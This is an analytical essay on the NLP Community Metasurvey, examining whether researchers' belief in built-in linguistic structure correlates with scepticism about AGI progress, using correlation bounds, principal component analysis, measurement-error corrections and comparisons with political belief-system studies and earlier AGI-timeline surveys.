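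According to the 95% intervals in the table of published correlations, a correlation of +0.42 in the sample is compatible with anything from about +0.33 to +0.51 among researchers in general. Ignoring signs, the interval for understanding and structure overlaps heavily with the one for understanding and progress, so the difference between 0.38 and 0.42 is too small to interpret.

The limit of 0.28 also applies only to the sample. If the sample figure for structure and progress were exactly −0.28, the interval would run from about −0.38 to −0.18. A true correlation somewhat stronger than −0.28 is therefore possible, but one of −0.5 would be very hard to reconcile with the survey. These calculations assume random sampling, which the Metasurvey did not use, so the real uncertainty is greater.

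If the true correlation were a fairly weak −0.16, about five in six random samples of this size would give a significant negative result, but fewer than half would if it were −0.10. A non-significant result would therefore be poor evidence that the two opinions are unrelated.

With 496 pairs and a 5% significance threshold, about 25 correlations would pass by chance even if none of the opinions were related. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the correlation needed to pass to about 0.21. All 20 listed correlations are well above that. The chance that a single pair of unrelated statements would have a correlation as large as 0.28 is less than one in a million.

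Choosing the 20 largest correlations out of 417 also favours pairs whose correlations are inflated by chance. Their true correlations are probably a little smaller than the printed ones, but the bias can't be large because most of the printed figures are more than five times their typical sampling error.

The correction matters more for someone who searches the heat map for a link between built-in structure and AGI. Four statements concern scale and structure and four concern AGI and its risks, and many of the sixteen pairings could be justified. If all sixteen true correlations were zero and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 56%. The real chance is probably somewhat lower, because the same people answered related statements and the tests are therefore not independent. Correcting for sixteen tests raises the threshold for a significant correlation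 to about 0.16, the same size as the guess from multiplying the two known correlations.

Someone who had chosen to compare the structure and progress items before seeing the results could use the ordinary threshold of 0.11. The survey team didn't announce such a test, so a claim about the link made after looking at the heat map should meet the stricter threshold.

### How many people must hold both views

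The agreement rates also provide evidence that doesn't depend on correlations. The earlier minimum of 40% for accepting the progress item while rejecting the scaling item is 57% plus 83% minus 100%. The same calculation gives the minimum overlap for any pair of answers, and the maximum is the smaller of the two percentages.

The limit of 0.28 then narrows the range, if one again treats the statements as yes-or-no questions.

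| Combination of answers | Range from agreement rates alone | Range with the 0.28 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accept progress, reject scaling | 40–57% | 42–53% |
| Accept revolution, reject scaling | 56–73% | 56–65% |
| Accept structure and revolution | 23–50% | 30–43% |
| Accept structure and progress | 7–50% | 22–35% |

At least 70% (40 of the 57) of the people who saw recent large-scale modelling as a significant step towards AGI did not think that scaling up existing techniques would solve every important problem even in NLP. They evidently thought that large models were part of the way to AGI and that something else would be needed too. A majority of all respondents both thought AI could plausibly transform society this century and rejected the claim about scaling.

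At least 23% of respondents accepted both the structure item and the revolution item, which is almost half of those who accepted the structure item. With the correlation limit, the figure rises to about 30%, or three in five of them. This overlap is a problem for a strong version of the hypothesis, on which anyone who wants built-in structure thinks powerful AI is out of reach. Respondents who accepted both may still have expected AGI late, since the revolution item isn't about AGI.

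For structure and progress, the agreement rates alone are almost useless, because they allow an overlap anywhere from 7% to 50%. An overlap of 7% would mean that nearly all believers in structure denied any significant progress towards AGI, while 50% would mean that none of them did. The correlation limit rules out both extremes. Between about a fifth and a third of respondents gave the same pair of answers as Farid, Greta and Hiro, whose imaginary dates for AGI ranged from 2030 to 2120. The survey therefore gives a rough size for this group, but it doesn't show which of the three its members most resemble.

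All these overlaps are approximate because each agreement rate excludes the people who opted out of that statement, a slightly different group each time. For three-quarters of the statements, fewer than 10% opted out. But if 10% opted out of the progress item and an entirely different 10% opted out of the scaling item, about 51% of all respondents would have accepted the progress item and 75% would have rejected the scaling item. The guaranteed overlap would then fall from 40% to 26%. On the same assumption, the minimum overlap for structure and revolution would fall from 23% to 11%.

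Such a neat separation is unlikely, since people who opt out of one statement about the distant future will often opt out of another. The paper's own figures do seem to show a smaller effect of this kind. Of the respondents who expected NLP to have a good effect on the world, 32% also thought an AI catastrophe plausible. Since 87% expected a good effect, about 28% should hold both views, but Michael and colleagues report 23%, probably because they included people who opted out in the total. A similar reduction would lower the 40% to about 33%.

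## Whether researchers divide into optimist and pessimist camps

Even if pairs of statements correlate only weakly, responses across the whole survey may still form a pattern. Michael and colleagues suggest that researchers may hold distinct "LM optimist" and "LM pessimist" positions (LM stands for language model). Optimists believe scaling could solve most NLP problems and might lead to AGI. Pessimists believe the field focuses too much on scaling, that AGI is less likely, and that researchers should learn more from linguistics, cognitive science and other fields. If most researchers belonged to one of these camps, the hypothesis would be nearly right, because belief in built-in structure and doubt about AGI would be parts of the same outlook.

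The suggestion is based on the understanding item, which correlates with five statements from other sections. Three are the structure, scaling and progress items. People who thought a text-only model could understand language were also less likely to say there is too much focus on scale (−0.35) or to want more insights from other fields (−0.30). But there is little evidence that views on AGI belong with these opinions. Of the four statements on AGI and major risks, only the progress item is among the 20 strongest correlations between sections. It appears twice, each time paired with a statement about language understanding.

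Michael and colleagues warn that "individuals cannot be cleanly split into these camps". To analyse more than two statements at once, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises many answers in a few scores.

### How principal component analysis works

The team ordered the opinion answers as it had for the correlations and scored them in steps of 0.5, from −1 for disagree to +1 for agree. It turned each possible answer to a background question, such as country or job sector, into a separate feature, scored 1 for respondents who gave that answer and 0 for everyone else. This produced 101 numbers for each respondent, 32 for opinions and 69 for background.

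The software then subtracts the average from each feature and finds the first component, which is the weighted sum of features with the largest variance across respondents. The weights, called loadings, must have squares that add up to 1, since otherwise making all the weights bigger would increase the variance. The second component has the largest variance of all weighted sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

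This example uses only the understanding and progress items and assumes that their answers are equally spread out, average 0 and have a correlation of +0.42. Plotted with one item on each axis, the respondents form a cloud stretched along the diagonal from "disagree with both" to "agree with both". That diagonal is the first component, and each item has a loading of about 0.71 on it. Someone who agrees with one item (1) and weakly agrees with the other (0.5) scores 0.71 × 1 + 0.71 × 0.5, or about 1.07. The first component captures (1 + 0.42) ÷ 2, or 71%, of the variance. The second component is at right angles to the first and captures the remaining 29%. It separates people who agree more with one item from people who agree more with the other. If the two opinions were unrelated, each component would capture half the variance.

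### The two largest components

Michael and colleagues print only the five largest loadings for each component. A negative loading means that people who score high on the component tend to reject the statement.

| "Scaling Maximalism" (11.7% of variance) | Loading | "Concern about Fast Progress" (5.5% of variance) | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text-only model could understand language | +0.36 | AGI should be a priority for NLP researchers | +0.48 |
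| A multimodal model could understand language | +0.29 | Recent large-scale modelling is a significant step towards AGI | +0.38 |
| The carbon footprint of large models is a major concern | −0.29 | Releasing easily misused systems is unethical | +0.28 |
| The field focuses too much on scale | −0.28 | The carbon footprint of large models is a major concern | +0.26 |
| Linguistic structure is necessary | −0.26 | AI could transform society this century | +0.24 |

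The team chose the names informally, and "Scaling Maximalism" is a slightly odd choice because the scaling item is not among the five. It may be missing because only 17% agreed with it, and a statement that most people reject has less variance to contribute. "Confidence in language models" would probably be a better name. The component's direction is also arbitrary, so reversing every sign would turn it into "LM pessimism".

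High scorers on the second component see progress towards AGI but also tend to worry about misuse and carbon emissions, so the component is not a form of optimism. High scorers on the first component tend to dismiss the worry about carbon. A third component, which Michael and colleagues call "Deep Learning Pessimism" (5.2%), combines doubts about research on explaining how models work with a belief that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe. "Pessimist" could therefore describe someone who doubts what language models can do, dislikes the direction of AI, or thinks poorly of the research.

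### One worldview or two dimensions

At first sight, opinions about methods and opinions about AGI lie mostly on separate dimensions. No AGI statement is among the five with the largest loadings on the first component, and no statement about linguistic structure or scaling is among the top five on the second. If a single worldview joined the two kinds of opinion, one would expect the AGI statements to have large loadings on the first component.

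The AGI statements dominate a component of their own, but this doesn't show that opinions about AGI are independent of opinions about methods, because PCA always produces uncorrelated components, even from correlated opinions. If the survey had contained only the structure and progress items, with a correlation of −0.28, the first component would contrast the two items and capture 64% of the variance, while the second would add them together and capture 36%. These components would be uncorrelated even though the opinions were correlated.

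The squares of each component's 101 loadings add up to 1, and the five printed loadings account for 44% of that total for the first component and 58% for the second. The unprinted loadings on the first component could include eight almost as large as the structure item's, and the progress item's could be one of them.

The progress item probably has a fairly large positive loading on the first component. A component contributes to the correlation between two statements in proportion to its variance multiplied by both statements' loadings on it. The understanding item's loading on the second component can be no larger than 0.24, the smallest loading printed. If about half of all answers were weak, the second component can explain at most about 0.2 of the +0.42 correlation between understanding and progress. The rest has to come from other components, and the obvious candidate is the first,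 on which the understanding item has the largest loading.

A loading of +0.15 for the progress item would be enough for the first component to contribute about −0.17 to the correlation between structure and progress. The second component could strengthen or cancel this effect, because the structure item's loading on it could be anywhere from −0.24 to +0.24. Most likely, opinions about methods and AGI progress are somewhat related because both partly reflect confidence in language models, but much of the disagreement about AGI has little to do with methods.

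The background features also make the percentages look smaller. They outnumber the opinions by more than two to one but, judging from the published shares for each answer, supply only roughly a quarter of the total variance, because a feature that is either 0 or 1 varies much less than an answer between −1 and +1. As a share of the variance in opinions alone, the first component would then come to about 15% or 16%, and the first two together to about 23%.

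Even the corrected figures are far from what two uniform camps would produce. If everyone belonged to one of two camps that gave opposite answers to every statement, a single component would explain all the variance in opinions. In the survey, Michael and colleagues needed eight components to cover 41.1% of the total variance and 34 to cover 80%. They conclude that dividing researchers into a few opposing camps, such as pro-scale and anti-scale, would miss a great deal of disagreement within each camp.

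Even a larger first component wouldn't have shown that researchers divide into camps. Michael and colleagues call their analysis "clustering", but PCA finds dimensions along which people differ, not groups of people. People differ in height, for example, but most are neither very tall nor very short. To find camps, one would plot everyone's score on the first component and look for two humps with a gap between them. The paper has no such chart, so most respondents may well be near the middle.

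### How tightly political beliefs hang together

Political scientists have long studied which opinions go together. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, used "constraint" to mean how well one of a person's attitudes predicts the others. Among 1958 candidates for the United States Congress, the average association between opinions on two domestic issues was 0.53, and between opinions on a domestic and a foreign issue it was 0.25. Among the general public, the figures were 0.23 and 0.11.

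The correlation between the structure and progress items is probably around −0.1 or −0.2. That is about as strong as the links Converse found between domestic and foreign issues, and probably closer to his figure for the public than to his figure for the candidates. The comparison is rough because Converse used a different measure, which tends to give higher values than a Spearman correlation.

*Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) estimates the size of the first component, the share of variation in Americans' policy opinions that follows a single ideological dimension.

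| Group | Variation explained by one dimension |
|---|---|
| US state legislators | 55% |
| US citizens, on the same issues | 15% |
| US citizens with high political knowledge | 23% |
| US citizens with low political knowledge | 12% |
| NLP researchers, opinions and background | 11.7% |
| NLP researchers, opinions only (rough estimate) | 15–16% |

By this measure, NLP researchers' opinions about their own field are about as weakly correlated with each other as ordinary Americans' opinions about politics, and far more weakly than politicians'. A second dimension raises the figure for citizens to 24%, again close to the estimate for NLP researchers. The match is partly luck, because Lauderdale and colleagues modelled a hidden opinion behind each answer, whereas PCA uses the answers themselves and finds the direction that best fits the sample. The Metasurvey also covers subjects as different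 as anonymous peer review and nuclear-level catastrophe, which lowers the share that any one dimension can explain.

Still, the looseness is a little surprising, because Converse expected people who think about a subject often to have more tightly connected beliefs about it. But he also thought the connections came less from logic than from the "packages" in which people pick up ideas from others, which may help explain the looseness. American politicians get such packages from their parties. A package can seem natural only because it is familiar. Visitors who knew the Amish were surprised that the Shakers, another religious community that withdrew from the world, prized technology and built a forerunner of the washing machine. Similarly, a researcher who wants built-in grammar and expects AGI soon may seem inconsistent only because the combination is unfamiliar.

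A weak overall pattern can also hide strong patterns in smaller groups. *Neither Ideologues nor Agnostics* (Baldassarri and Goldberg, 2014) divides Americans into three types: ideologues, whose opinions are consistently liberal or conservative; agnostics, whose opinions are only weakly connected; and alternatives, who combine moral conservatism with liberal economic views or the reverse. Pooling such groups can make opposite trends cancel out. Some NLP researchers might expect AGI late because they think the right structure is missing, while others expect it soon because they think that structure is within reach. If the two groups were equally large and had equally strong but opposite correlations, the overall correlation could be close to zero even though structure mattered to everyone's forecast.

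Scholars disagree about whether American politics contains such opposing patterns. In a chapter of *Theories and Methods for a Cognitive Macro-Sociology of Culture* written with Stephen Vaisey, Boutyline (2017) compares 44 demographic groups and finds that they differ in how strongly their beliefs are organised but not in which beliefs go together. If the same is true of NLP researchers, hidden opposing groups are unlikely, but the Metasurvey's published figures can't settle this.

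Boutyline and Vaisey also mapped 40 political beliefs as a network in which stronger correlations were shorter links. The most central was whether people considered themselves liberal or conservative, which lay on 35% of the shortest paths between other beliefs, compared with 12% for the next most central. *What Is Central to Political Belief System Networks?* (Brandt, Sibley and Osborne, 2019) similarly found that in New Zealand, attachments to parties and political labels were more central than positions on issues.

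The Metasurvey didn't ask respondents whether they identified with a camp, so it can't show whether such a label accounts for the correlations among their opinions. The understanding item comes closest to being a hub. In a network of the 20 strongest correlations, the only path from the progress item to the structure item passes through it.

Even if researchers' opinions were strongly correlated, someone who changed one opinion would not necessarily change the others. In survey experiments with both the public and political elites, Coppock and Green (2022) found that a change in one attitude need not lead to changes in related ones, even among people whose attitudes normally go together. A researcher who became convinced that language models need no built-in grammar might therefore keep the same AGI forecast.

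## How wording, measurement error and sampling could hide or inflate the link

Researchers' opinions may appear loosely connected partly because of the survey itself. People answer carelessly or inconsistently, some wordings make them more likely to agree, and those who respond may differ from those who don't. Some of these distortions hide a real link between belief in built-in structure and doubt about AGI, while others could make one appear where none exists.

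This section gauges the size of each distortion by starting from two possible values for the unpublished correlation between the structure and progress items: −0.28, the most negative value that the list of 20 allows, and −0.16, a guess made by multiplying the two known correlations.

### Answers that would change on another day

A researcher with almost no leaning either way on whether NLP needs explicit linguistic structure might weakly agree on Monday, after watching a model misread a contract, and weakly disagree by Friday. The survey team told undecided people to pick a side, so her answer depends partly on the day she responds. This random variation is unrelated to her view of AGI, so it pushes any correlation towards zero.

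The reliability of a question is the share of the variation in answers that reflects lasting differences between people and not such noise. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman, who also gave his name to the rank correlation, published a way to correct for it:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of first item × reliability of second item).

If both items have a reliability of 0.6, correcting for measurement error means dividing the observed correlation by 0.6. A correlation of −0.28 then becomes about −0.47, and −0.16 becomes about −0.27. With the stronger correlation, the two opinions would share 22% of their variation instead of 8%.

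Michael and colleagues questioned each respondent only once, so the reliability of the survey's statements is unknown. The best available guide is research on other surveys, such as Alwin and Krosnick's *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement* (1991). They estimated reliability for 96 attitude questions from American studies that put the same questions to the same people three times. Their method separates noise, which weakens the correlation between any two rounds equally, from real changes of mind, which accumulate over time. Suppose answers correlate at 0.50 between the first and second rounds, 0.50 between the second and third, and 0.42 between the first and third. If only real change lowered the correlations, the last one would be 0.50 × 0.50, or 0.25. Dividing 0.25 by 0.42 gives a reliability of about 0.60.

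The average for the 96 questions was 0.58. It was only 0.47 for the 14 questions in agree/disagree form, but those dealt with subjects on which answers were unreliable in general, so the format may not be to blame. Other studies give a wide range of figures:

- Antoun and Cernat (2026), in *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures*, put the average at about 0.77 for self-assessments, such as satisfaction with life, in seven countries. For factual questions it was about 0.94.
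- Hout and Hastings (2016), in *Reliability of the Core Items in the General Social Survey*, examined 293 questions from a long-running American survey. More than half had a reliability below 0.70, and 15 were below 0.40.
- *Single-Item Reliability* reports 0.64 or 0.88 for the same question, on how well college teachers teach, depending on the method of estimation.

| Reliability of both items | −0.28 becomes | −0.16 becomes |
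|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | −0.60 | −0.34 |
| 0.60 | −0.47 | −0.27 |
| 0.77 | −0.36 | −0.21 |
| 0.88 | −0.32 | −0.18 |

NLP researchers have thought far more about these subjects than most people have about the questions in a general survey, which should make their answers more reliable. Alwin and Krosnick also found that reliability rose with schooling. In their 1980 data, it averaged 0.77 among college graduates and 0.61 among people who had not finished secondary school. But the Metasurvey's statements are abstract and concern the future, which could make answers less reliable. A reliability between 0.6 and 0.8 seems a reasonable guess.

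The lack of a neutral answer probably did little harm. Alwin and Krosnick found that three-point scales were less reliable than two-point and four-point ones, although they had expected a middle option to improve reliability.

Spearman's correction makes the estimated correlation stronger but no more certain. With reliabilities of 0.6, it changes the 95% interval around −0.28 from (−0.38, −0.18) to (−0.63, −0.30). The correction also assumes that noise in one answer is unrelated to noise in the other. If Ines had just tried an impressive new model, her passing mood might have led her to reject the structure item and accept the progress item, which would have strengthened the negative correlation.

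The correction also doesn't help when people consistently mean different things by a word. Hiro, who thinks AGI must be able to repair a roof, would use the same definition every time, so his answers would count as perfectly reliable. But differences between his definition and Farid's could still hide a link between belief in structure and expectations about any one kind of AGI.

### Noise in the item that connects the other two

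Unreliable answers also affect the guess of −0.16. This guess assumes that opinions on structure and progress are connected only through opinions on whether a text-only model could understand language, so it is the product of their correlations with the understanding item. Noise in the answers to that item weakens both correlations.

Dividing the product by the reliability of the understanding item corrects for this. With a reliability of 0.6, the expected correlation between the actual answers on structure and progress is −0.16 ÷ 0.6, or about −0.27. This matches the corrected figure in the table only by coincidence, because it has not yet been corrected for noise in the structure and progress items. Correcting for that noise too would give a correlation of about −0.44 between the opinions themselves.

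The prediction of −0.27 is just within the limit of −0.28. If the reliability were below about 0.57, the prediction would fall outside the limit, and some other factor would have to be pushing the relationship between the two opinions the other way. The missing figure is therefore more likely to be near −0.2 than near −0.1, if the understanding item is the main connection.

### Coarse answers and opt-outs

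The survey offered only four answers, so two people who both "weakly agree" may hold considerably different views. Statisticians can allow for this with a polychoric correlation, which estimates how strongly two opinions would correlate if people could report them on a continuous scale. The method assumes that each opinion follows a bell curve, which the answer options divide into ranges. It estimates the boundaries between ranges from the share of people who gave each answer, then finds the correlation that best reproduces the number of people with each pair of answers.

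If the four answers were equally common, an observed correlation of −0.28 would correspond to about −0.32 on continuous scales. With only yes-or-no answers, it would correspond to about −0.43, so four options preserve most of the information. These estimates assume that views follow a bell curve, which might be wrong. If researchers were divided into two camps with few people in between, four answers would lose even less information.

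Applying this correction in full and then dividing by a published reliability would be a mistake, because some apparent unreliability comes from people rounding their opinions to fit the options. Alwin and Krosnick mention that reliability estimates based on polychoric correlations were generally higher than their own.

Placing opt-outs in the middle of the ranking matters even less, as Michael and colleagues found when they excluded them. By a rough calculation, if 10% of respondents opted out of the structure item and a separate 10% opted out of the progress item, a correlation of −0.28 would shrink only to about −0.25. If the same people opted out of both, it would hardly change.

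### The habit of agreeing

Some people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence. They would agree with both the structure item and the progress item more often than others, which adds a positive correlation between the two items and can mask a negative one.

Suppose acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with survey items regardless of their content, accounted for 10% of the variation in answers to each item and was unrelated to people's opinions. The observed correlation would then be 0.9 times the correlation without acquiescence, plus 0.1. An observed correlation of −0.28 would correspond to −0.42 without acquiescence, −0.16 to −0.29, and zero to −0.11.

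The habit is probably not this strong. Smith (2009), in a methodological report for the General Social Survey, notes that researchers have generally found people more inclined to accept a statement than to reject it. The usual remedy is to replace "agree" and "disagree" with answers that fit the question. For example, a survey could ask how necessary linguistic structure will be, with answers from "not at all" to "essential". In *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned people to different formats and found that agree/disagree answers were of much lower quality.

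*Much ado about acquiescence* (2015), however, found little evidence that such rewriting improves the data. In *Investigating acquiescence response bias in a few Swedish questions*, Wessman (2023) found that the tailored answer options produced more positive responses than the agree/disagree format, the opposite of what acquiescence would predict.

A few of the Metasurvey's results fit a mild habit of agreeing with statements. Average agreement across the 32 statements was about 57%, and 14 of the 20 strongest correlations between sections are positive. Neither result is strong evidence of the habit, because several of the statements are criticisms of the field that one would expect the same people to accept. The "Concern about Fast Progress" component is more suggestive, because all five of its largest loadings are positive. Some people who score high on it may just tend to agree with any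 statement, but a general worry about powerful technology would explain the same pattern.

Acquiescence can't be overwhelming, since only 17% accepted the scaling item and the correlation between understanding and structure was −0.38. Researchers also dispute claims as part of their work. The share of respondents who agree regardless of an item's content seems more likely to be well below 10%.

Michael and colleagues could have measured acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content, by showing a random half of respondents a negated version of each statement. They considered this but rejected it, partly because it would have complicated the analysis. They also thought that the people who would attack an opinion might not be exactly those who would defend its negation. Anyone with the individual answers could still run a simple check. Few people could consistently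 accept both the scaling item and the structure item, so a large overlap would be a sign of acquiescence or careless reading.

### Answers that show which side someone is on

Although acquiescence hides a negative correlation, loyalty to a camp can create one. Michael and colleagues suggest that a response could reflect "identification with (or rejection of) an already-known ideological camp". A researcher who agrees with the structure item to protest the excitement about scaling might reject the progress item for the same reason. She may have no settled view on whether NLP needs grammar, and may privately expect AGI in fifteen years.

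The strong wording of the statements may have encouraged people to answer according to their camp, since Michael and colleagues chose it partly to make the statements point to existing camps. They also told respondents to expect the survey to take about 20 minutes, which leaves less than 20 seconds for each of the 32 opinions and 32 predictions. They warn that people may have replaced hard questions with easier ones. If someone answered both the structure and progress items by asking herself "Am I impressed by language models?", the two answers would be linked even if her considered opinions were not.

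The arithmetic is the same as for acquiescence, with the sign reversed. If camp loyalty accounted for 10% of the variation in each item and pushed the two answers in opposite directions, an observed correlation of −0.28 would shrink to −0.20 without it, and one of −0.16 would shrink to −0.07. An observed correlation of −0.10 could be due entirely to loyalty.

There are two reasons to doubt that the effect is much larger than this. The survey published only aggregate results, so respondents could not impress colleagues with their individual answers, although they could still try to influence the totals. Also, if loyalty were very strong, the structure and progress items would probably have made the list of 20.

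Camp loyalty distorts a test of whether believing in built-in structure leads researchers to expect AGI later. For the broader question of which opinions people express together, it is part of the answer.

### Who answered

A sample with too many Americans or academics can still give the right correlation. The mix matters if the two opinions are linked differently in different groups, or if the groups differ on average in both opinions.

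If industry researchers differ from academics only in their average opinions, having too few of them in the sample probably has little effect on the correlation. Suppose that 30% of industry researchers and 55% of academics accept the structure item, that 75% and 52% accept the progress item, and that the two opinions are unrelated within each group. The correlation in the combined sample is then about −0.04 if industry researchers make up 22% of it, and about −0.06 if they make up 50%.

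Asia is harder to assess because only about 26 respondents lived in Asia or the Pacific, too few to tell a correlation of 0.3 from zero. Michael and colleagues point to research showing that American and Chinese machine-learning researchers largely cite separate bodies of work, so the two opinions may also be related differently in each group. If the overall correlation is −0.28 but the two opinions are unrelated in Asia, weighting Asian responses to match Asia's 26% share of the society's membership would weaken the overall correlation to about −0.23. If the correlation in Asia is −0.50, the same weighting would strengthen the overall correlation to about −0.32.

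If the large number of Twitter users affects the link, the effect is probably to inflate it, because people who follow the same online arguments are more likely to learn which opinions are supposed to go together. Comparing the 248 respondents who used Twitter for NLP with the 69 who didn't could test this, but the two correlations would have to differ by nearly 0.3 to be distinguishable from chance.

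The survey also left out people who might hold the most extreme views. Respondents needed two recent papers in the society's main venues, which excluded theoretical linguists who publish elsewhere and staff at AI laboratories who build large models but publish little. If the linguists strongly favour built-in structure and the laboratory staff strongly oppose it, the survey covered only the middle of the range of opinion. Restricting the range this way usually weakens a correlation. For example, height predicts success at basketball less well among professionals, because nearly all of them are tall.

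Suppose opinion on structure varies 1.5 times as much in the wider field as among the respondents, as measured by the standard deviation. Suppose also that a given difference in opinion on structure goes with the same difference in opinion on progress, and that the remaining variation in opinion on progress is unchanged. With a correlation r in the sample and a ratio of k between the two spreads, the correlation in the wider field is

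kr ÷ √(1 − r² + k²r²).

For r = −0.28 and k = 1.5, this is −0.42 ÷ 1.05, or about −0.40. An observed −0.16 would become about −0.24.

A ratio of 1.5 is probably too high for the answers themselves. The structure item already splits respondents evenly, so its answers have nearly as much spread as a four-option scale allows. If half of the answers on each side were weak, even a field in which everyone fully agreed or fully disagreed would have only 1.26 times the spread. That would turn −0.28 into about −0.35. A ratio of 1.5 makes sense only for the underlying opinions, whose spread isn't limited by the scale.

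The sample might be more divided than the field, because a survey about controversies attracts people who enjoy them, and people with moderate views may not have bothered to respond. If opinion on built-in structure varied only 0.8 times as much in the wider field, the correlation would shrink from −0.28 to about −0.23. The excluded groups might also follow a different pattern, for example if many laboratory researchers share Sutton's low opinion of both built-in structure and language models.

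### Why the team did not reweight

To match the society's membership, the team would have had to count each American respondent about 0.6 times and each of the 26 or so respondents from Asia or the Pacific about 3.25 times. Those 26 or so would then have counted as about 85 people.

Michael and colleagues give two reasons, besides the added noise, for not reweighting their results. They had no reliable figures for active authors, the population they wanted to describe, so they would have had to match the society's membership instead. Many members are students or do not publish regularly, so this could have introduced a new bias. The team also expected the few respondents living in Asia to differ from other researchers there, in which case giving them more weight would have corrected the geographic imbalance but magnified less visible ones.

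The team had good reasons not to weight the responses by region alone. Doing so would have made the 327 responses about as informative as a random sample of 218, raising the threshold for a significant correlation from 0.11 to about 0.13. Weighting also couldn't have accounted for the linguists and laboratory staff outside the target group, because they weren't in the sample. Still, the team could have published reweighted correlations alongside the originals. Similar results would have given readers less reason to worry about the regional imbalance.

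### The likely size of the distortions

Random error in the answers is probably the largest distortion whose direction is reasonably clear, and it makes the link look weaker. If the missing correlation is between −0.1 and −0.2, and the reliability of both items is between 0.6 and 0.8, the correlation between the underlying opinions would be roughly −0.13 to −0.33. Coarse answers also weaken the measured link, but only a little, and the treatment of opt-outs has a negligible effect.

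Acquiescence and camp loyalty together could hide or inflate the link. If each accounted for 10% of the variation in answers, their opposing effects would cancel out, but the added variation would still weaken the correlation, so an observed −0.28 would reflect an underlying −0.35. There is no good evidence about how strong either effect is among NLP researchers. The effect of sampling is equally uncertain. A lack of respondents with extreme views would hide part of the link, heavy Twitter use would exaggerate it, and the shortage of respondents from Asia could do either.

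Researchers can get a large correlation by choosing only the corrections that strengthen the link. Removing 10% for acquiescence, dividing by a reliability of 0.6 and then widening the range by 1.5 would turn a correlation of −0.28 into about −0.83. Removing 10% for camp loyalty instead, and assuming that the field is less divided than the sample, would turn the same correlation into about −0.16.

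## What other expert surveys show about methods and AGI

The Metasurvey's respondents gave no dates for AGI, but three earlier surveys asked experts both when human-level AI would arrive and what kind of research would produce it. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) describes the opinions of people at a 2009 conference on AGI. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports a poll of people at a conference held by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013.

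These surveys are now mostly of historical interest. They come from a time when neural networks were one of many candidate methods, and none included a question about whether scaling would be enough. But each collected opinions from the same people about both methods and when AGI would arrive, which testing the hypothesis requires.

### Surveys that asked about methods and dates

| Survey | Responses | Question about methods | Median date for a 50% chance | Smallest significant correlation |
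|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues | 21 | Which approach the first AGI would use | 2040 (passing the Turing test) | 0.43 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 35 | How similar it would be to a human brain | 2050 | 0.35 |
| Müller and Bostrom | 170 | Which approaches might contribute most | 2040 | 0.15 |

The last column, calculated from the sample sizes, shows how strong a correlation must be to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level in a single test. If the true link between methods and dates is about as strong as the likely link in the Metasurvey (−0.1 or −0.2), the two smaller surveys were very unlikely to detect it.

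The 2009 respondents chose among neural networks, probability theory, evolutionary learning, a large hand-coded knowledge base and several other approaches, including a combination of many of them. The hand-coded knowledge base is the closest to built-in structure. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, found that none of the specific approaches had strong support from more than a few people, while most favoured the combination. Because most respondents gave the same answer, their choices do little to distinguish those who expect AGI early from those who expect it late.

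The summary does link one method to timing, reporting that a few respondents were very optimistic about robotics as the way to reach AGI fairly soon, while the rest thought robots were probably unnecessary. A few people at one conference are very weak evidence, but if anything this goes against the hypothesis, because the people who thought AGI needed a particular ingredient expected it soon. They may have been optimistic because they believed they knew the right route.

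Baum and colleagues also asked how $100 billion a year in funding would change respondents' predicted dates. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, it moved the predictions by only a few years, though a typing error led some respondents to consider $1 billion instead. Many thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable researchers. Yet the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of passing the Turing test (conversing well enough to be taken for a human) by 2020 and a 50% chance by 2040. Evidently, people in this group could believe that AGI needs new ideas and still expect it within a few decades.

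However, AI Impacts suggests that people who attend a conference on building AGI are probably optimistic about when it will arrive. At a 2006 conference of AI researchers, most of whom did not work on AGI, 41% of 123 voters thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said "never". Researchers who have given up on AGI because they think it needs an undiscovered kind of structure have little reason to attend an AGI conference. The link could therefore be weak among the attendees even if it was strong in the field as a whole.

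Sandberg and Bostrom instead asked how closely the first human-level AI would resemble biology. Of the 32 people who answered, 8 expected it to be extremely close to biology, for example a simulation of a whole brain, 12 expected it to be substantially inspired by biology, and 12 expected it to be completely artificial. These answers don't translate well into opinions about built-in structure. Someone who wants hand-written logical rules might choose "completely artificial", while someone who wants mechanisms copied from human cognition would probably choose "substantially inspired by biology".

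They then calculated the correlations between all pairs of answers and corrected for the number of tests. Three correlations remained significant, and none of them linked the type of AI to a date. The strongest, at 0.8, was between giving a later date for a 10% chance of human-level AI and expecting its consequences to be neutral. With about 120 tests and 32 people, a correlation had to exceed roughly 0.59 to remain significant. A true correlation of 0.28 would have had only about a 2% chance of reaching that threshold, so the lack of a significant correlation between the type of AI and dates is almost uninformative.

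Respondents gave more revealing answers when asked to name a milestone that would lead them to expect human-level AI within five years. Several named simulating an animal's brain, such as a mouse's, a dog's or a monkey's. One answered "Agreement that we now understand the core algorithms used inside the human brain". This person seems to think that AGI could follow quickly once researchers know which mechanisms to build, so their date for AGI depends on how soon they expect that discovery. No later survey seems to have included a direct question about the delay between such a discovery and AGI.

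### The one direct test

Müller and Bostrom designed their survey partly to find out whether people who favour particular methods give different dates for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. For example, they wanted to know whether people who think AI needs a body expect it to take longer. They first asked respondents which of 17 options might contribute most to such AI, then asked for the years by which it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They report finding no "relevant correlations" between the two sets of answers.

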